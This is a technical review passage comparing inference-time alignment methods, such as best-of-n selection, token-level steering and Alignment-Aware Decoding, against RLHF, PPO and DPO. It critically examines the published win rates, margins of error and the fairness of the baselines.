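Choosing n requires an estimate of true quality at each candidate value. OpenAI's method of counting subsets provides one, but it needs the true quality of every response in the pool. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, need it for only one response per prompt, such as the response a user has already rated. For each prompt, they draw M more responses from the reference model and score them all. The estimate for that prompt is

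v + w × (y − g).

Here y is the true quality of the rated response and g is a model's prediction of it. The first term, v, is the average predicted quality of the winner over all subsets of n responses from the pool. The weight w estimates how much more likely best-of-n is to return the rated response than a single draw is. If no responses repeat and L of the M others score lower,

w = n × C(L, n − 1) / C(M, n − 1),

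where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 4 and M = 100, a response that outscores 90 of the others has a weight of 2.9, and one that outscores 50 has a weight of 0.5. If the first was predicted to have a quality of 0.7 but turns out to be wrong, with a quality of 0, the correction is −2.0. The estimate for one prompt can therefore be far outside the possible range, and only the average over many prompts is meaningful.

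Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust, because it is correct on average if either the predictions or the weights are correct on average. Here the sampled weights are, so bad predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. The same pool can be used for every n up to M + 1.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with three reference models and two scorers, using 512 stored responses per question. In each of 500 repetitions, they revealed whether one response to each of 3,973 questions was correct. The estimates were nearly unbiased but became very noisy at large n, where only the highest-scoring responses have much weight. At n = 256, the data provided about as much information as 25 questions would. Typical errors were 4 to 10 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

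At n = 256, using the predictions alone gave a smaller typical error than the doubly robust method in all six combinations, but those estimates were biased and their intervals never contained the true value. The doubly robust method therefore has the advantage of low bias, but it is not more accurate at every n.

Noise also makes it risky to pick the n with the highest estimate. With Qwen3.5-4B and the weaker scorer, a single draw was best, but picking the highest estimate led to a harmful n in 73% of repetitions and lost 0.8 points of accuracy on average. A more cautious rule is to pick the n whose improvement has the highest lower confidence bound, and to keep n = 1 if no bound is above zero. This reduced the harmful choices to 14% and the average loss to 0.2 points. But caution reduces the gain when the scorer is good. With Gemma-2-2B and the stronger scorer, the cautious rule gained 20.6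 points, compared with 22.9 for the highest estimate and 23.7 for always using n = 256.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison between alignment methods starts from the same model and uses the same prompt format, temperature and truncation. Otherwise, a method may win because it had better candidates. The methods should also learn from the same preference data. If one uses a public reward model trained on a million comparisons and another trains on 60,000, the result may mostly reflect the extra data.

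Every baseline needs to be tuned as carefully as the new method, including the choice of n or beta, on prompts outside the test set. Tuning on the test prompts favors settings that score well by chance. If ten settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest win rate among them on 300 prompts will be about 4 points too high on average.

Researchers should report the compute used for training and for each answer, including the compute used by the scorer. In one test in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, best-of-4 matched the reward of the paper's method but used about twice the compute.

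The judge should have no part in selection or training. It should come from a different model family than the scorer and be trained on different preference data. People should check at least a sample of its decisions, because a second model may still share the scorer's mistakes.

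## Quality compared with RLHF and direct preference optimisation

Comparisons between selection and preference training rarely meet all these conditions. Most use small test sets and a reward model as the judge, and researchers who propose a selection method usually train the competing models themselves.

### Early comparisons

Two early projects that used human judges reached different results. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their model's answers less than best-of-64 did. In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 test bed for learning from feedback, human raters slightly preferred PPO to best-of-n.

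Mudgal and colleagues compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Every method started from PaLM 2-XXS, which they trained with PPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a different safeguard against overfitting. DPO and IPO learned from fresh pairs of the model's own responses, ranked by the same reward that the selection methods used. The researchers varied the training penalty and the strength of selection, then plotted quality against KL divergence for each method.

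| Task | Judge | Order at equal KL divergence, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | Token count | Best-of-n and blockwise CD-Q; token-level control; PPO, DPO and IPO |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | PaLM 2-L | Best-of-n; blockwise control; token-level control, little better than the trained models |
| Summaries | PaLM 2-L | Best-of-n; blockwise CD-Q; IPO |

The measurements, if anything, favoured the trained models. For best-of-n and blockwise control, Mudgal and colleagues plotted an upper bound on the divergence, so the true curves may be better. The plots also show divergence over whole responses, which PPO, DPO and IPO optimise, whereas token-level control optimises divergence one token at a time.

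Best-of-n takes more compute at inference than a trained model to reach the same divergence from the reference model. It needs about 400 draws per answer to reach 5 nats, while a trained model needs one. With a budget of eight draws, best-of-n reaches only 1.2 nats, so an operator could get better answers from a trained model even though best-of-n gives better answers at equal divergence.

### FaRMA, PPO and DPO

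Rashid and colleagues compared FaRMA, their token-level scorer, with PPO and DPO on the same starting models. The table gives average rewards from a separate reward model, with standard errors.

| Method | Summaries, Llama-3.2-1B, 100 prompts | Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B, 50 prompts | Varied instructions, Zephyr-7B, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | −1.62 ± 0.28 |
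| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | −1.20 ± 0.21 |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 1.73 ± 0.17 | −1.22 ± 0.29 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | not tested |

FaRMA and the trained models score nearly the same in every column, but the test could have missed a large difference. If the samples are independent, the 95% margin of error for the gap between FaRMA and DPO is about 0.46 on summaries, which is over 40% of FaRMA's gain. On dialogue, the margin is 0.49 and FaRMA's gain is 0.62. On the varied instructions, even FaRMA's lead over the unsteered model could be due to chance.

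The baselines may also have had room to improve, since Rashid and colleagues trained DPO with LoRA for a single epoch and trained PPO on only 10,000 episodes.

CARDS, which resamples passages until they pass a threshold, scored 1.92 on dialogue, the same as PPO. One of its published answers is a reason to distrust that score. When a user asked what can guide us to be morally good, the steered model asked what the user meant by "our" and then wrote several sentences about a protein in HIV. Rashid and colleagues set the CARDS threshold to DPO's average reward, which suggests that CARDS selected passages with the same reward model that scored the results.

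### MARA's lead over RLHF, DPO and Aligner

*Token-level Accept or Reject* claims much larger differences. Its introduction reports that MARA, the accept-or-reject classifier, improved by 31.8% over RLHF, 18.8% over DPO and 8.8% over Aligner, the 7B model that rewrites finished answers. These are preference rates for Llama 3.1-8B alone, averaged over two training datasets.

The main comparison covers all seven models and the three test sets of 199, 700 and 488 prompts, with the classifiers trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. With no ties and an even split, the margins of error are about 14, 7 and 9 points respectively. In the next table, a result counts as clear if it exceeds its margin.

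| Opponent | Average preference rate | Equivalent win rate | Clear wins for MARA | Clear losses | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | +18.65% | 59% | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| DPO | +12.59% | 56% | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Aligner | +2.74% | 51% | 6 | 4 | 11 |

Ties would narrow the margins of error, so some of the unclear results may be real differences. Two of the clear wins over RLHF exceed their margins by less than a quarter of a point.

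MARA's lead over RLHF is therefore larger than chance would explain, but its lead over DPO depends heavily on the model. Against DPO, only two of the nine results for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 are clear, while all six are clear for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and v0.3. Against Aligner, every clear win is with a Mistral model and every clear loss is with a Llama model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Aligner does well on Llama because its developers trained it using Llama models.

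The baselines for Mistral look weak. MARA's preference rates on the three test sets were +5%, +14% and +5% over the original Mistral-7B-v0.2, but +23%, +27% and +22% over the DPO-trained version. The simplest explanation is that DPO training made this model worse, in which case much of MARA's advantage may come from doing less damage to a model that Mistral had already tuned. The rates don't prove this, because a model can have a higher preference rate over the better of two opponents, particularly when a win requires a better score on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

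The headline figure has the same problem. It is the average of +43% over RLHF after training on HH-RLHF and +20.5% after training on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, MARA's preference rate over the baseline labelled SFT was only +24%, so the RLHF model was apparently worse than one with no preference training. The headline lead over Aligner is also weakly supported. All eight results in this part of the paper are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 prompts per dataset, and an average over 400 prompts would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. In the main comparison, the same Llama 3.1-8B trailed Aligner by an average of 4.8%.

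The researchers trained the RLHF and DPO baselines from the same Instruct models with LLaMA-Factory, a public toolkit. The paper does not name a separate judge for the comparisons. If the reward and cost models used to train MARA also decided the winners, MARA had an advantage over DPO and Aligner, which were not trained on those models' scores. The choice of reward weights for the Mistral models may also have made MARA look better, because the paper reports all four settings on the same test sets.

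### Steered pretrained models and official instruct versions

Hu and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the instruct models released by the developers of Qwen3 and Llama. They compared these with the pretrained versions, which they steered at tokens where the model was uncertain. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the pretrained Qwen3 models matched their instruct versions on most tests. The tests covered harmful requests, everyday instructions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

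Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the answers to 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions on a scale from 1 to 10, so that they would not rely only on their reward model.

| Model | Test | Pretrained | Steered | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Everyday instructions | 6.66 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
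| Qwen3-4B | Everyday instructions | 7.17 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Everyday instructions | 3.99 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

For Qwen, GPT-4o's ratings support the claim. It rated the steered models level with the instruct models on everyday instructions and higher on harmful requests, though the reward model scored the 4B instruct model above the steered one on harmful requests, by 17.92 to 15.45. The tests did not measure needless refusals, and the limit of 256 tokens per answer may have lowered the instruct models' scores if they tend to write longer answers.

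For Llama, Hu and colleagues report that the steered models matched the instruct models on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. The 3B results do not support the safety claim. GPT-4o rated the steered model 5.33 and the instruct model 9.04, and the reward model also scored the instruct model higher.

Steering here also required training. Each value model was as large as the model it steered and learned from about 117,000 responses scored by an 8B reward model. This took a few hours on one H200 GPU, far less than it takes to produce an instruct model.

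Wang and colleagues also steer pretrained models, but they use an existing reward model and train nothing. Their method, Energy-Based Decoding, repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer:

1. Draw four complete answers from the pretrained model and score them.
2. Start from the best one. Express all later scores in standard deviations from the average of these four.
3. Divide the current answer into 12 blocks, choose a boundary at random, keep the text before it and have the model write a new ending.
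4. If the new answer scores higher, keep it. If it scores lower, keep it with probability exp(beta × (new score − old score)), where beta is 3.5.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 12 rewrites, then return the current answer.

The search has a 17% chance of accepting a rewrite that scores half a standard deviation lower than the current answer. Occasionally accepting a worse answer lets the search abandon an opening that looked good but doesn't lead to a good answer.

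This is a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is too large to compute. The acceptance rule does not need the reference model's probabilities because the new ending already comes from that model, so likely endings come up more often. Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure samples from the tilted distribution if it runs for long enough. Their proof assumes that the chance of cutting at a given token does not depend on the answer, but in the procedure as described it depends on the answer's length. With 12 equal blocks, for example, the boundaries fall at multiples of 10 in a 120-token answer and multiples of 11 in a 132-token answer. Even if the assumption held, 12 rewrites would only approximate the tilted distribution.

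The gains over ordinary sampling were large for some models. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2 and average accuracy on three sets of science, mathematics and programming problems.

| Pretrained model | AlpacaEval 2, one draw | AlpacaEval 2, Energy-Based Decoding | Accuracy, one draw | Accuracy, Energy-Based Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 3.9 | 15.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 10.8% | 16.8% |
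| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 21.0 | 39.8% | 55.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 14.6 | 28.2 | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 44.5 | 54.4% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that the method closed much of the gap to the post-trained versions of these models, and occasionally matched or exceeded them. They also checked whether the steered models got the same questions right as their post-trained counterparts. Across five pairs of models and 1,000 questions, the average correlation in correctness between the paired models rose from 0.26 to 0.39. They interpret this as a shift towards the behaviour of post-trained models, but the correlation could also have risen because the steered models failed to answer less often.

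The experiments included no best-of-n baseline, so they do not show whether the rewriting helps. Each rewrite replaces about half the answer on average, and the whole process takes roughly as much computation as ten complete draws, so the natural comparison would have been best-of-10 with the same reward model. The rewrites must also run in sequence. For Qwen3-8B, an answer to an open-ended prompt took 415 seconds on average, compared with 21 for one draw.

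### Causes of the gaps

Much of Llama's shortfall comes from a lack of good candidates. When asked how to wrap a present neatly, the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B generated an answer that described the question as "like a problem in calculus". Hu and colleagues found that 17% to 21% of three-word sequences in the pretrained Llama models' answers were repeats, compared with 3% to 7% for Qwen3. A scorer that chooses among ten tokens at a time cannot easily turn such text into a good answer.

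Pretrained Qwen3 is much closer to being an assistant. In one published example, the 4B version refused to help with hacking and called itself "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". Its pretraining data evidently included answers from chat assistants. Selection only has to make this existing behaviour more frequent, so Qwen's results may not carry over to models pretrained on other text.

Wang and colleagues show in a small experiment how training can supply what selection lacks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly, a set of general instructions with answers, and tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems.

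| Llama 3.1 8B | One draw | Energy-Based Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| After SFT on Dolly | 4.8% | 13.6% |

Selection raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points after fine-tuning, but by less than one point before it. In the earlier case, selection increased the share of responses with an answer in the required format from 3.5% to 31%, but almost none of the additional answers were correct. Selection has to find a good answer again for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning can apply what the model learns from one prompt to thousands of others.

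Token-level methods are also prone to short-sighted choices. In experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, token-level control did well on length, where ending or continuing a reply immediately affects the reward, but did little for helpfulness, which depends on many later words. PPO must also determine which tokens contributed to a reward, but it can average over thousands of responses and adjusts later tokens along with earlier ones.

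A poor token score can change which approach looks better. On everyday instructions, Qwen3-4B's reward-model score was 9.70 when Hu and colleagues steered every token and 11.07 when they steered only uncertain ones. Its instruct version scored 10.06. The gaps are small for 100 prompts, but steering every token scored below the instruct version and steering only uncertain tokens scored above it.

Selection has an advantage over PPO because PPO training can be unstable. PPO updates the language model and a critic together, using a frozen copy and a reward model, and the responses it learns from change as the model changes. A bad learning rate or too weak a penalty can leave the model worse than it was at the start, as seems to have happened to some of MARA's baselines. Best-of-n can't damage the language model in this way because the model stays frozen. If the scorer is useless, the user gets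 a random draw from the reference model, but a scorer that systematically prefers bad answers can still do harm.

Training can also move a model further from its starting point than intended, including on prompts where it was already good. In the dialogue test by Rashid and colleagues, ten answers to the same prompt overlapped more after preference training. Their average ROUGE-L score, which measures shared word sequences, was 0.29 for the original model, 0.34 after DPO, 0.42 after PPO and 0.24 with FaRMA. On summaries, all four scores were between 0.20 and 0.21, so preference training does not always reduce variety.

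With a practical number of draws, best-of-n can move only a short way from the reference model. Training can move further, which is an advantage when the reward is reliable and good answers are rare.

### Adding selection to a preference-trained model

Selection can be combined with DPO. Mudgal and colleagues took a value model trained for the original PaLM 2-XXS and used it, without retraining, to choose among passages from the DPO-trained version. With eight candidates per passage, the combination was about 5 nats from the original model, half from DPO and half from selection. Its win rate was similar to that of selection alone with 32 candidates. It needed only a quarter as many candidates because DPO training had already improved them.

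When the goal was longer replies, choosing passages from the original model beat best-of-n on the DPO model at an equal number of draws. This held with 4, 8 and 16 candidates, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. For helpful and harmless dialogue, both methods used the DPO model with four candidates, and choosing passages did as well as choosing complete responses. The large advantage on length may therefore not extend to preferences.

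*Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses the DPO-trained model to supply both the candidates and part of the score. It corrects for the reference model's influence on the tilted distribution. In the sky example with beta at 1, the vague atmospheric answer has a tilted probability of 0.38 and the scattering answer 0.34, even though scattering has the higher reward. The vague answer is ahead because the reference model gave it a higher probability to begin with. Dividing each tilted probability by the reference probability removes this influence and gives 0.5 for the ocean answer, 1.3 for the atmospheric one and 3.4 for scattering, which matches the order of the rewards.

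The method applies this division at every token:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities of the DPO-trained model and of the SFT model from which its training started.
2. Keep the tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the DPO model's top token.
3. Choose the token with the highest ratio of DPO probability to SFT probability.

Suppose the SFT model gives "it" a probability of 0.50 and "air" 0.06, and DPO changes these to 0.45 and 0.20. Greedy decoding from the DPO model still chooses "it". The ratios of DPO to SFT probability are 0.9 and 3.3, so Alignment-Aware Decoding chooses "air". Without the cut-off in step 2, a nonsensical token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would be chosen instead.

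The researchers tested Alignment-Aware Decoding on OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers released both the SFT and DPO versions. GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. In a separate study, 40 people made 502 comparisons of answers from a 3B Llama model. The table shows how often the judges preferred Alignment-Aware Decoding.

| Opponent | OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4 Turbo | OLMo-2-13B, GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3B, people |
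|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, greedy | 91.6% | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| DPO model, greedy | 71.5% | 75.2% | 58.7% |
| Best of two draws from the DPO model | 64.6% | 65.2% | 73.5% |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 58.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% |

Emulated fine-tuning uses the same two models as Alignment-Aware Decoding, but it amplifies the change from DPO instead of ranking tokens by that change alone. Emulated fine-tuning and best-of-2 use about as much compute as Alignment-Aware Decoding, while greedy decoding uses half as much.

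With 805 prompts, all the OLMo-2 results are well beyond chance. The 58.7% win rate against greedy DPO in the human evaluation is less certain. If the comparisons were divided evenly among the four opponents, each had about 125, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. The gains also vary with the model and data. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 0.6B Qwen model trained on the Nectar preference dataset won only 44% of comparisons against greedy DPO.

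People rated best-of-2 lowest of all the methods, below even greedy decoding from the SFT model, whereas the reward model had ranked it above both greedy methods. Best-of-2 sampled its candidates with top-p 0.9, which can introduce errors that greedy decoding avoids, and choosing between only two candidates may not make up for them. Because best-of-2 was rated so low, beating it is weak evidence that a method works well.

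The method requires the exact SFT model, which limits its practical use because many developers publish only the final version. When the researchers replaced the 8B SFT model with a 1B Llama Instruct model, the average reward on Argilla, a set of chat preferences, fell from 5.90 to 2.79, barely above the 2.55 of greedy DPO. Results were also mixed for models trained with PPO. In theory, PPO's target is the same tilted distribution, so the ratio should recover the reward for these models too. The researchers attribute the mixed results to PPO not preserving the probability gap between the two models, which their method relies on.

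Other scorers have also improved preference-trained models. RAM's small aligners raised the win rates of DPO-trained models by one to seven points. Hu and colleagues found that sparse steering improved instruct models, but improved pretrained models more.

The improved answers can also serve as training data. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* started with a model trained on a tenth of a preference dataset, built new pairs in which the method's answer was preferred over an ordinary sample, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the model's average reward with a single ordinary sample was close to that of a model trained on the full dataset.
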